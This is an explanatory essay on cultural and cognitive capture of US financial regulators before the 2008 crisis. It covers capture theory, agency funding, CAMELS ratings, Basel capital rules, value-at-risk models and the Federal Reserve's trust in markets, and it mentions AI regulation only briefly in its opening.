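# Cultural and cognitive capture of financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, and what it suggests for AI regulators

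## Regulatory capture and the American financial regulators before 2008

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The idea is decades old, but it came into everyday use after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when large American banks and securities firms failed, or survived only with public money, while under federal supervision. Critics more often complained that officials had sincerely come to judge risk much as the bankers did; few claimed that the firms had bribed or bullied the agencies. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where since 2023 regulators have begun to rely on definitions, thresholds and tests from the companies they oversee.

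### What capture means

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily" to serve that industry. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back makers of substitute products, or fix prices. Firms with enough political power usually prefer barriers against new competitors to money, because new competitors would share the money. According to Stigler, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had used its power to decide whether a new bank gets deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

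In this picture, a political party sells regulation in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. The public could in principle outbid the industry, since it loses more than the industry gains. It rarely does, because each voter loses only a little and would spend more than that finding out about it, while the firms have enough at stake to justify a campaign.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers associated it with him. In a later note, he told researchers to infer a law's purpose from whom it benefited. This method is doubtful because almost any regulation benefits somebody, so researchers will nearly always find a beneficiary, and finding one proves very little about the law's purpose.

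That objection is central to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and it shapes their definition of capture, which is used here. Regulation is captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things: give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry knowingly pushed for the move, hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because the benefit may come from a mistake, a coincidence, or a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms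 are the bigger problem.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without any. The distinction depends on harm, not motive, so an agency could act entirely for the industry and still count as weakly captured if its regulation left the public better off. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If so, the usual remedy is to repair regulation, whereas Stigler and many of his successors favored deregulation.

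The traditional explanation for how an industry captures its regulator is material self-interest, and *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes several channels. The crudest is bribery. An agency may also depend on the firms it regulates for its budget, firms can support legislators who then press the agency through its oversight committees, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The legislative channel, at least, was well funded. *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?* (Pagliari, 2012) cites $2.7 billion of reported federal lobbying by the financial sector between 1999 and 2008, though this figure measures effort and is weak evidence of how much the money changed policy.

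In cultural capture, the industry also influences what regulators believe. Kwak traces this influence to shared identity, the industry's status and personal relationships. It can affect officials who gain nothing and act in good conscience, so rules against bribes and conflicts of interest do not prevent it.

### Who supervised whom

Before 2008 the United States had no single financial regulator. A bank's supervisor depended mainly on its charter, the licence that allows it to operate. Since 1863 the founders of a commercial bank have been able to choose a national or state charter. Thrifts, savings institutions that developed to finance home ownership, had a similar choice. Separate laws governed securities firms.

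| Federal agency | Main firms under its supervision | Source of its money |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks | Fees from those banks |
| Federal Reserve | State banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System; the parent companies of commercial banks | Interest on the Treasury securities it held |
| FDIC | Other insured state banks, and state savings banks | The deposit insurance funds |
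| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings and loan associations, and federal savings banks | Fees from those thrifts |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stockbrokers, investment banks and the securities markets | Annual appropriations from Congress |

State banks also answered to their own state's regulator and paid it fees. The FDIC had backup authority over every bank whose deposits it insured. Congress created the OTS, the youngest of the five, in 1989, near the end of the savings and loan crisis. Between 1984 and 1990, 721 savings and loan associations failed, about a fifth of the industry.

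The Federal Reserve looked after growth and inflation, the FDIC after its insurance fund, and the OCC and OTS after the soundness of their banks and thrifts. No agency had protecting borrowers as its main job until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. In *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, the lawyer and former bank executive Lawrence Baxter points out that the OCC was founded to build up a system of national banks, so promoting those banks was part of its implicit mandate. When such an agency favours its banks, it may believe it is doing its duty even if outsiders see capture. Baxter also doubts that any one part of the industry could easily capture all the regulators together, since they often disagreed in public.

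A bank that disliked its supervisor could change its charter, sometimes to one with much lower fees. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006) reports that a bank with $3.5 billion of assets would have paid the OCC $569,000 for supervision in 2002, but would have paid South Dakota $175,000 under a charter from that state. The state could charge less because it shared the work with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, neither of which billed the bank.

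In 1994, 28 national banks switched to state charters, and 15 more followed in 1995. The OCC responded by cutting its fees, especially for the largest banks. In January 2004 it added an advantage no state could match, issuing rules that freed national banks from many state laws on lending and deposits, so that a bank with branches across the country could work under one set of rules. JPMorgan Chase moved from a New York charter to a national one that November, though Blair and Kushmeider do not tie the move to the new rules. By the end of 2004, 13 banks held half the industry's assets, so a single conversion like JPMorgan Chase's could shift a large block of fees from one agency to another.

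Blair and Kushmeider, who were economists at the FDIC, worried that this competition would leave agencies without the money to examine large and complicated banks properly. The FDIC had its own stake in the argument, but the OCC, on the other side, was also dissatisfied. Its *Reforming the Funding of Bank Supervision* (2001) called the way supervision was funded a fundamental flaw. The following year its head, John D. Hawke Jr., told North Carolina bankers that the system forced supervisors to raise fees in bad times, when banks could least afford them (OCC, 2002). There was still a respectable case for fees. According to another OCC speech (2002), the founders of the national banking system chose them to keep supervision out of the annual fight over the federal budget. Fees therefore protect an agency from pressure through legislators but make it depend on the banks. The OTS was also funded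 by fees and had the same dependence.

### Examinations and ratings

Supervision happens largely through examinations, in which examiners review a bank's loans, accounts and internal controls, question its managers, and judge whether it is sound. Most banks were examined periodically, typically once a year, but the largest had examiners on site all the time. At the end of 2004 the OCC kept a full-time team of anywhere from a few people to 50 at each of its 25 largest banks, and sent in specialists in subjects such as derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). These resident examiners could learn far more about a bank than an annual visitor could, but they also spent their working lives among its staff. Pagliari describes this as a paradox of financial regulation, because supervisors need to be close to firms to understand them, but that closeness also exposes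 them to undue influence.

The examination ends in a grade, known as the CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of the six from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and then give the bank an overall score on the same scale. The version in use before the crisis was the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996); the FFIEC, or Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, is the body through which the banking agencies agree on common standards. Its overall scores mean roughly this:

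- 1: sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses.
- 2: fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that management can correct.
- 3: some cause for concern and more supervision than usual, though failure looks unlikely.
- 4: unsafe or unsound practices, usually calling for formal enforcement, with failure a distinct possibility.
- 5: failure highly probable without immediate outside help.

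Examiners can give some components more weight than others in the overall score, which is not an average, and they give special consideration to management. They tell the bank's directors and senior managers the result but keep it from the public.

The 1996 revision added the sixth letter, for market risk. It also gave more prominence to risk management by telling examiners to consider, under all six headings, how well management could "identify, measure, monitor, and control" its risks. This was reasonable, since a bank can hardly manage a risk it cannot measure. But it meant that a grade depended partly on the quality of the bank's systems, not just the size of its bets, and an examiner with too much faith in those systems could rate the bank too highly. The FFIEC conceded that the ratings would always involve subjective judgment. It received 55 comments on the draft, 34 of them from banks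 and thrifts and five from trade associations. The rest came from state banking departments, Federal Reserve offices, consultants and examiners, and no consumer group commented.

How much bank supervisors should focus on a bank's systems rather than its actual risks is still in dispute. In May 2026 the banking agencies proposed the first update to the CAMELS system for rating banks since 1996. According to *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), the update is meant to put more emphasis on material financial risks and less on policies, procedures and documentation.

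### Capital, leverage and the crash

Capital, the C in CAMELS, is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. It takes losses before depositors and other lenders do. Leverage is total assets divided by capital, so a bank that funds assets of 100 with 96 of borrowed money and 4 of capital has leverage of 25.

| | At the start | Assets fall 2% | Assets fall 4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assets | 100 | 98 | 96 |
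| Owed to depositors and other lenders | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Capital | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Leverage | 25 | 49 | No capital left |

If a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4, a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out the owners. Leverage appeals to owners because it also magnifies gains. If the assets gain 1 percent, capital rises from 4 to 5 and the owners are 25 percent richer, before interest and other costs. With capital of 10, the same gain would make them only 10 percent richer. Owners therefore often want less capital than a cautious regulator would, and much of bank regulation is an argument about how much capital banks need.

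In the middle column, a fall of 2 percent leaves the bank with some capital but nearly doubles its leverage. To get back to 25 without new money from its owners, the bank would have to sell 48 of its 98 in assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. If many banks try this at once, the selling pushes prices down and all of them lose more capital.

The assets that mattered most in 2007 were American home loans. A subprime mortgage is a loan to a borrower with a weak credit record, usually at a higher interest rate. In a process called securitization, lenders sold such loans to banks or other firms, which pooled thousands of them and sold bonds backed by the homeowners' payments. The bonds came in layers. If the bottom layer made up 5% of the pool, it absorbed losses up to 5% of the pool's value before investors in higher layers lost anything. Rating agencies gave the top layers very high grades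 even where the underlying loans were subprime. Layering protected investors as long as defaults were scattered, but the protection was much weaker against a fall in house prices across the country. Lenders that sold their loans quickly also had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay. Banks kept many of the bonds or backed other entities that held them. Kwak notes that all four banking agencies had relaxed the capital requirements on such products, which let banks expand the business without setting much capital aside.

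House prices peaked in 2006. During 2007 subprime defaults rose, specialist lenders collapsed, and by August banks had become wary of lending to one another because nobody could be sure who held the losses. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns lost its short-term funding, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. The thrift IndyMac failed in July. The worst came in September, when the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage-finance companies. That month Lehman Brothers also went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG. The OTS closed Washington Mutual, the country's largest thrift, whose banking business went to JPMorgan Chase. In October Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system.

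Firms supervised by several different agencies got into trouble. The SEC supervised Bear Stearns, Lehman and Merrill Lynch, and the OTS supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual. The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup, which needed government capital twice in 2008, and the OCC supervised Citigroup's main bank. Agencies' dependence on fees may explain some of this trouble, but not all of it, because neither the Federal Reserve nor the SEC relied on fees from the firms it supervised for its funding.

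## 1988 to 2004: banks' own risk models enter the capital rules

Fees cannot explain why the Federal Reserve misjudged the firms it supervised, but the way it and the other banking agencies measured risk might. In 1988 the agencies based banks' capital requirements on a short list of fixed numbers that supervisors had chosen. By 2004 they had agreed in principle to let the largest banks calculate much of their requirement with their own statistical models.

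### The fixed weights of 1988

Basel I was the first capital agreement of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from a dozen rich countries that meets in Switzerland. The Committee cannot make law, so each country writes its standards into national rules. The American agencies did so in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. Under the agreement, published as *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), a bank multiplied each asset by a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent, added up the results, and held capital of at least 8 percent of the total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, because in most countries lenders had lost very little on them. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan and $4 for a $100 mortgage.

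The Committee acknowledged that these weights rested on "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use them to price loans. A loan to the safest manufacturer required the same $8 of capital as a loan to a failing restaurant, so a bank could improve its return by selling the safe loan and keeping the risky one. Hall's *Basel II* gives this practice, called "regulatory capital arbitrage", as one reason supervisors set out to replace the agreement. *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models* (Hellwig and Staub, 1996) summarizes a panel at which Hellwig, an economist, cited evidence that the weights had also led banks to shift from other loans into mortgages, which were riskier than their weight implied. However, because the weights were fixed, a bank could not lower them by changing its own estimates.

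Banks could also hold mortgages as securities. In November 2001 the four banking agencies announced what bankers call the recourse rule (Federal Reserve, *Agencies Adopt Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests Final Rule*, 2001). The agencies now based the risk weight of securitizations on their credit ratings (*Securitisation News and Developments*, 2001). Securities with the top rating, AAA, had a weight of 20 percent.

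| What the bank holds | Weight | Capital at 8% | Assets per dollar of capital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 of home loans | 50% | $4.00 | $25.00 |
| $100 of AAA-rated securities backed by home loans | 20% | $1.60 | $62.50 |

The lower figure had some logic, since investors in the bottom layers of a securitization take the first losses. The agencies also now generally required a bank that kept a bottom layer to hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of it. Kwak's charge that the agencies relaxed the requirements on structured products therefore fits the top layers much better than the bottom ones. For the top layers, the agencies relied on ratings from firms that the issuers of the securities paid.

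Seven academics, most at the London School of Economics, had already questioned a similar use of ratings in May 2001, when they commented on the Committee's draft of a new agreement. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), they warned that the rating agencies were unregulated, that the agencies' forecasts conflicted, and that outsiders could hardly observe the quality of those forecasts.

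American rules also required a commercial bank's capital to be at least 3 or 4 percent of its total assets, however safe those assets looked. This leverage limit stopped a bank from running its whole business at 62 times its capital, as the $1.60 requirement alone would have allowed. But a bank comfortably inside the limit could add AAA-rated mortgage securities with less than half the capital it needed for the mortgages themselves.

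### From J.P. Morgan to Basel

Basel I dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It set no common capital charge for market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions, so in April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard way to calculate one. By then the big trading banks had their own method, value at risk (VaR), which estimates the loss that a portfolio has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a specified period. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, its owner should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much larger the losses on those days could be.

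J.P. Morgan did much to spread the method. Its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a short report every afternoon on how much the whole bank might lose by the next day. He also led the study group that wrote *Derivatives: Practices and Principles* (1993) for the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, central bankers and academics. The study group recommended that derivatives dealers measure their market risk every day as value at risk (VaR). In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method and the necessary data for free as RiskMetrics. Banks without a research department could now calculate VaR, and the industry had something close to a common standard before regulators had settled on theirs.

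The banks objected to the 1993 proposal. According to the Basel Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995), they complained that the standard calculation ignored the most accurate techniques, gave too little credit for diversification, and fitted badly with their own systems. Many added that calculating the same risk in two ways would waste money.

In 1994 the Committee tested whether it could trust the banks' models. It gave 15 banks an identical portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each to calculate the ten-day VaR at 99 percent. The answers varied widely. Some banks used a few months of price history and others several years, and they disagreed about how to add up different kinds of risk. Even after the Committee's task force allowed for misread positions and different treatments of options, only slightly more than half the answers were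 reasonably close together. The Committee nevertheless called the results "sufficiently reassuring" to go on. That was a generous reading, although Charles Freeland of the Bank for International Settlements, where the Committee meets, told Hellwig's panel that later tests with tighter settings had produced much closer results. Even close agreement would have shown only that the banks measured risk in similar ways, since they could all have been wrong.

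In April 1995 the Basel Committee proposed letting banks choose between the standard calculation and their own models, and it adopted the scheme in January 1996 as the Market Risk Amendment. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) describes the main feature of the proposal as a response to "the industry's request". Banks also won some concessions on the details. The 1995 draft had made them add up their interest-rate, currency, share and commodity risks as if the worst happened in all four at once. The final version let them assume that some of these risks would offset each other, if their supervisor approved the method. Banks also objected to the multiplier, the number by which the Committee scaled up each bank's VaR to get the capital charge. Many called it too high and some said accurate models needed none, but the Committee kept it at 3.

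This record meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The industry knew what it wanted, pushed for it and got most of it, but it is much harder to show that the change went against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. Kwak makes the same point about the agencies' policies in general. Each had a plausible defense, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad. Pagliari reports that scholars have written of "transnational regulatory capture" at the Committee, but also cites a critique of the term.

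### The rule of 1996

The American agencies adopted the amendment that September. The FDIC applied it to banks whose trading activity was at least 10 percent of their assets or at least $1 billion, which covered very few of the banks it supervised. A bank that used its own model had to calculate VaR daily at a 99 percent confidence level, assuming a ten-day price movement and using at least a year of past prices. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last 60 business days.

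Suppose a bank has a trading portfolio of $1 billion whose value typically moves by 1 percent a day, and gains and losses follow the bell curve. The calculation goes like this:

- One standard deviation is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million.
- On a bell curve, 99 percent of outcomes are better than a loss of 2.33 standard deviations, so the one-day VaR is $23.3 million.
- Multiplying by the square root of ten, about 3.16, stretches one day to ten and gives $73.7 million.
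- Multiplying by 3 gives a charge of about $221 million.

Suppose markets have a calm year and measured volatility falls to 0.5 percent a day. Once the 60-day average catches up, the charge halves to about $110 million, even though the bank's portfolio has not changed. The bank can pay out the spare capital, or double the portfolio to $2 billion and still meet the rule. For bonds whose prices have hardly moved, with volatility of 0.05 percent a day, the charge on $1 billion is only about $11 million.

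The Committee had warned in 1995 that a short price history could produce a very low estimate of risk if the period was unusually stable. It had asked for comments on requiring banks to calculate VaR over both a longer and a shorter period and use the higher figure. This would have raised the capital charge sooner once markets became volatile, although a long calm would still have produced low estimates. After receiving comments, the Committee decided that the costs outweighed the benefits.

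Banks also had to hold capital against specific risk, the risk that one issuer's securities fall for reasons particular to that issuer, such as a default. The banks had produced little evidence that their models measured this risk for bonds, so the Basel Committee set a minimum of half the standard charge. It dropped that minimum in 1997. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* instead required a bank whose model missed defaults and sudden events to multiply its estimate of specific risk by four until it could show that its methods had improved.

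Supervisors checked a model by backtesting, which means comparing its estimates with actual results. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out the method. The bank counted the days in the past year on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99 percent model should produce two or three of these exceptions in 250 trading days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
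|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Usually 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | Usually 4, and the supervisor could forbid the model |

The Committee conceded that the test was weak. There were so few exceptions that chance strongly affected the count, so no cut-off could catch every bad model without also rejecting many good ones. A model whose VaR covered only 98 percent of days, and so failed twice as often as it should, would still finish the year in the green zone about 44 percent of the time. The test also ignored the size of the losses, as Hellwig complained. A bank whose losses exceeded its VaR by $1 on three days scored worse than a bank whose losses exceeded it once by $1 billion.

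### Why supervisors accepted the models

Supervisors had good reasons to let banks use their own models. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, expected capital charges to follow banks' true risks more closely than before, and thought the models would let supervisors compare risks across banks and over time. Freeland argued that banking had become too fast and complex for regulatory norms to work on their own, and said that supervisors did not want to obstruct the banks' research with "Luddite rules". He also saw the scheme as a trade, since only banks with strong controls could use their models, and he personally cared more about those controls than about the numbers. A bank had to keep its risk controllers independent of its traders, involve senior managers, and test its portfolio against extreme events.

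Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation also supported the models, but he opposed leaving everything to the banks. He criticized a rival plan called pre-commitment, under which each bank would name its maximum trading loss in advance and face a penalty if it lost more. He compared this to a clearing house that lets every member guess its own deposit, and said any sane member would resign. The Committee's 99 percent confidence level, ten-day holding period and multiplier of 3 look fairly strict compared with that plan.

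Hellwig accepted that supervisors had no reasonable alternative to models, but he thought it paradoxical that they believed banks needed regulating and then depended entirely on the banks' own measurements to do it. If they trusted senior managers to run an honest risk department, he asked, why did they need a capital requirement? He also expected some banks to design models that kept required capital low, a suspicion that economists later tested with banks' own data. He doubted that supervisors could hire the staff to catch this, and he could not see the Federal Reserve Bank of New York matching the expertise at Morgan Guaranty, J.P. Morgan's main bank. Even supervisors who found a problem might not act on it, he said, and he explicitly mentioned regulatory capture.

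Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank thought people sometimes made too much of the gap in expertise between regulators and banks. A football referee, he said, does not have to play as well as the players. That comparison holds as long as the regulator can see what the bank is doing. Daniel Zuberbühler of the Swiss banking regulator pointed out that outsiders are always at a disadvantage against the people who built a model and use it every day. Swiss officials had discussed with bankers whether the regulator could bring in independent consultants or academics. The bankers rejected the idea, arguing that consultants might exploit the work for their own business and that academics would lack practical experience.

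### What the models left out

In 1996 the Committee listed weaknesses in banks' risk models. Extreme price moves happen more often than the bell curve implies, and the past can be a poor guide to the future. Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and many use shortcuts to value complicated instruments. The Committee had already noted in 1995 that a bank may be unable to sell its positions when it needs to. The multiplier of 3 was meant to cover all these problems. It was a judgment about how much extra capital would be enough, and nobody could derive it from the models.

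Such a multiplier misses some losses altogether. Suppose a $100 bond has a 0.7 percent chance of becoming worthless and no other risk. Because 0.7 percent is less than 1 percent, the bond's VaR at 99 percent is zero, and tripling it still gives zero. If a bank adds a second, unrelated bond of the same kind, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.4 percent, so the VaR of the pair is $100. Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that VaR marks a single point on the range of possible losses and does not measure the losses beyond it, and that for risks like these the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. They said that better measures already existed. The Basel Committee has since moved to one of them, expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

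Their main objection was that banks' models treated risk like the weather, which forecasts do not affect, whereas traders who act on a forecast of falling prices help to bring the fall about. This normally matters little, because some people sell while others buy. But if many banks use similar models, a fall in prices raises their measured risk at the same time, and they all sell to get back within their limits, which lowers prices further. In simulations that the academics cited, VaR rules made such falls deeper and longer by also constraining the bolder firms that would otherwise have bought. Regulators could therefore make the financial system more fragile by encouraging every bank to measure risk in the same way, even though each bank would look safer.

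Such crowding had occurred recently. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and when the trade began to lose money they tried to sell at the same time. Weeks earlier, similar crowding had nearly destroyed Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund bet that the prices of similar securities would converge, as they usually had. It began 1998 with assets worth more than 25 times its capital. After Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed to the safest and most easily sold assets, and bets that had looked unrelated lost money together. Other firms with similar positions were selling too. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing what a sudden collapse would do to markets,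 called a meeting at which 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

By 1998 supervisors had seen how a model could fail when markets stopped behaving as they had in the past and everyone wanted to sell. They could still reasonably conclude that banks needed better models, more stress tests and less borrowing. The fund's failure was an argument against relying on a model while holding little capital, and the Committee had at least required banks to hold capital equal to a multiple of their models' loss estimates.

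### Basel II and the mortgage formula

Zuberbühler had said in 1996 that he could accept models for market risk because trading was not usually a bank's core business. He said that he and his fellow bank supervisors would be sceptical if they had to accept models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers default, which was what usually caused Swiss banks to fail. By 1999 the Committee was proposing something close to the use of models for credit risk. It published a full draft in January 2001 and the final agreement, Basel II, in June 2004. Smaller banks could use fixed weights linked to credit ratings, while banks with approved systems could put their own estimates into a formula.

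For home mortgages, a bank estimated two numbers. PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses when that happens. The Committee fixed a third number, the correlation R, at 0.15 for mortgages. The capital required per dollar lent was:

**K = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]**

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ converts it back. The formula assumes that each borrower's fortunes depend partly on private luck and partly on the state of the economy, with R setting how much the economy counts. The part inside the square brackets estimates the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, then subtracts the defaults the bank expects in an average year, which it should already have covered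 through interest and reserves.

For a mortgage with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 20 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. The square root of 0.15 is 0.387, so the numerator is −2.33 + 1.20, or −1.13. Dividing by 0.922 gives about −1.23, which means that about 11 percent of these borrowers default in the very bad year. Subtracting the expected 1 percent leaves 10 percent, and multiplying that by the LGD gives 2 percent. The bank therefore needs about $2 of capital for $100 of mortgages, half of what Basel I required.

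The result depends heavily on the two estimates that the bank supplies:

| Probability of default | Loss given default | Capital per $100 of mortgages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 10% | $0.60 |
| 1% | 20% | $2.00 |
| 3% | 40% | $8.00 |

A fall in house prices raises both the chance of default and the loss from each default, because more borrowers owe more than their homes are worth and the lender recovers less from each sale. The Committee asked for long-run averages and for loss estimates that allowed for a downturn, but it accepted as little as five years of data. A bank that started in 2004 could therefore rely on records from 1999 onward, when American house prices had risen almost continuously.

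Daníelsson and colleagues thought that the 2001 draft went a long way toward fixing the faults of Basel I, but objected that it would make capital requirements move with the business cycle. Estimates of risk fall in a boom, when defaults are rare, which lets banks lend more, and rise in a recession, when banks have the least capital to spare. The introduction to their response ended with "Reconsider before it is too late." Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, more calmly described the same trade-off between better measurement of each bank's risk and larger swings in the economy.

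### The FDIC holds out

In late 2004 and early 2005 the American agencies asked 26 large banking organizations to estimate how Basel II would change their capital requirements, in an exercise called the fourth quantitative impact study. The banks estimated that their minimum required capital would fall by 15.5 percent overall, and by 26 percent or more at half of them. The overall requirement for home mortgages would fall by more than half. The banks also reported quite different requirements for similar risks.

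These results alarmed the FDIC, which had to pay depositors if a bank failed. It argued that the leverage limit had to stay because it was the one requirement a bank's estimates could not reduce. Some of the largest banks wanted to remove it. The agencies kept the limit, delayed Basel II, and restricted how far a bank's capital could fall in the new rules' first years. This dispute counts against any claim that the industry had captured the American banking regulators as a group. But the FDIC also had its own interest in protecting its insurance fund, so the dispute does not prove that its officials judged risk better than their colleagues elsewhere.

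The American Basel II rule took effect only in April 2008, months after the crisis had begun. Banks then had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones until they got permission to rely on the new ones, which the first American banks received in 2014. Basel II, including its mortgage formula, therefore cannot have caused the thin capital that American commercial banks held before the crash. Their mortgages were still under the fixed weights of 1988, and their mortgage securities were under the recourse rule of 2001.

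The 1996 trading rule, however, had been in force for a decade. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) identifies banks' trading positions as an important source of the losses and of the leverage that built up before them. It names the risks missing from the 1996 rule as a main contributing factor. The big American investment banks were under separate rules, and from 2004 the SEC let them use their own models to calculate their capital.

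## 1994 to 2007: the Federal Reserve's trust in markets and in large banks

When the Federal Reserve let banks measure their own trading risks, its leaders already believed that banks had good reason to measure them honestly. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman from 1987 to 2006, often argued that a bank that signs a contract with another firm will look into the firm's finances, ask for collateral and refuse to deal with reckless customers, because it loses money if the firm goes under. He thought that counterparties, the two sides of such a contract, did most of what people expected government examiners to do by watching each other. In April 1997 he said that private forces of this kind should "gradually displace many cumbersome, increasingly ineffective government structures".

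He also believed that derivatives made banking safer, because a bank could use them to pass a risk to someone better able to bear it. In October 2004 he told the American Bankers Association that "the financial system as a whole has become more resilient". He thought bankers knew more than their supervisors, and later testified that banks' loan officers "knew far more about the risks involved" than even the Fed's best regulator (quoted in Golub, Kaya and Reay 2015, *What Were They Thinking?*).

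In a May 2005 speech, Greenspan said that private regulation had proved "far better at constraining excessive risk-taking" than government regulation. As Golub and colleagues note, he also warned in that speech that the failure of one leading derivatives dealer could cause losses at other firms, and that firms' own stress tests might understate the danger. He still expected firms to deal with it out of self-interest.

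These beliefs affected the rules. In 1996 the Fed let banks hold less capital against assets they had insured with credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller covers the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults, in exchange for regular payments. Holding less capital makes sense if the seller can pay, but AIG, which had sold a great many of these swaps, could not have paid in 2008 without public money.

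### Brooksley Born's inquiry into derivatives

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees futures exchanges, asked for comments on whether it should do more about over-the-counter derivatives, which two firms arrange privately off exchanges. It did not propose a rule. Its head, the lawyer Brooksley Born, was worried about fraud, poor disclosure and too little capital in a market that no agency oversaw as a whole. The same day Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" about the request. In July Greenspan told Congress that regulating derivatives contracts that professionals negotiated privately was "unnecessary", beyond the ordinary supervision of the dealers.

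The three had one serious argument. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that swaps were a kind of future, a firm losing money on a swap might persuade a court that the contract had never been valid. Tens of trillions of dollars of such contracts existed. But the CFTC had already addressed much of this concern by saying that any new restrictions would apply only to contracts made later.

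That September, Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Its lenders were among the most sophisticated banks in the world, so if counterparties police each other, they should have policed this fund. Golub and colleagues quote the transcript of the Fed's rate-setting committee, which discussed the rescue on September 29. Peter Fisher, who ran the Fed's market operations, reported that the fund had $1.45 trillion of positions that did not appear on its balance sheet. He put the leverage on these at "100 to 1 or 200 to 1" and said he did not know how to calculate it. He said the financing had become enormous and "nobody realized it was happening". Greenspan said he could understand one bank missing it, but found the list of banks that had missed it "mind boggling". Governor Laurence Meyer complained that reporters calling him had known more about the fund than he did.

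Even so, in October Congress barred the CFTC from writing new rules on these derivatives for several months, and Born left office in 1999. That year a working group of regulators that included Greenspan recommended exempting privately negotiated derivatives from federal regulation, and Congress did so in 2000. Golub and colleagues found only two passing mentions of the fund at the committee's regular meetings from 1999 to 2006, and found it in 12 of the 14,253 Fed publications they searched from 1998 to 2008. The Fed forgot less than these counts suggest, because the working group had published a report on the fund in April 1999, but the episode did not change Greenspan's mind about derivatives.

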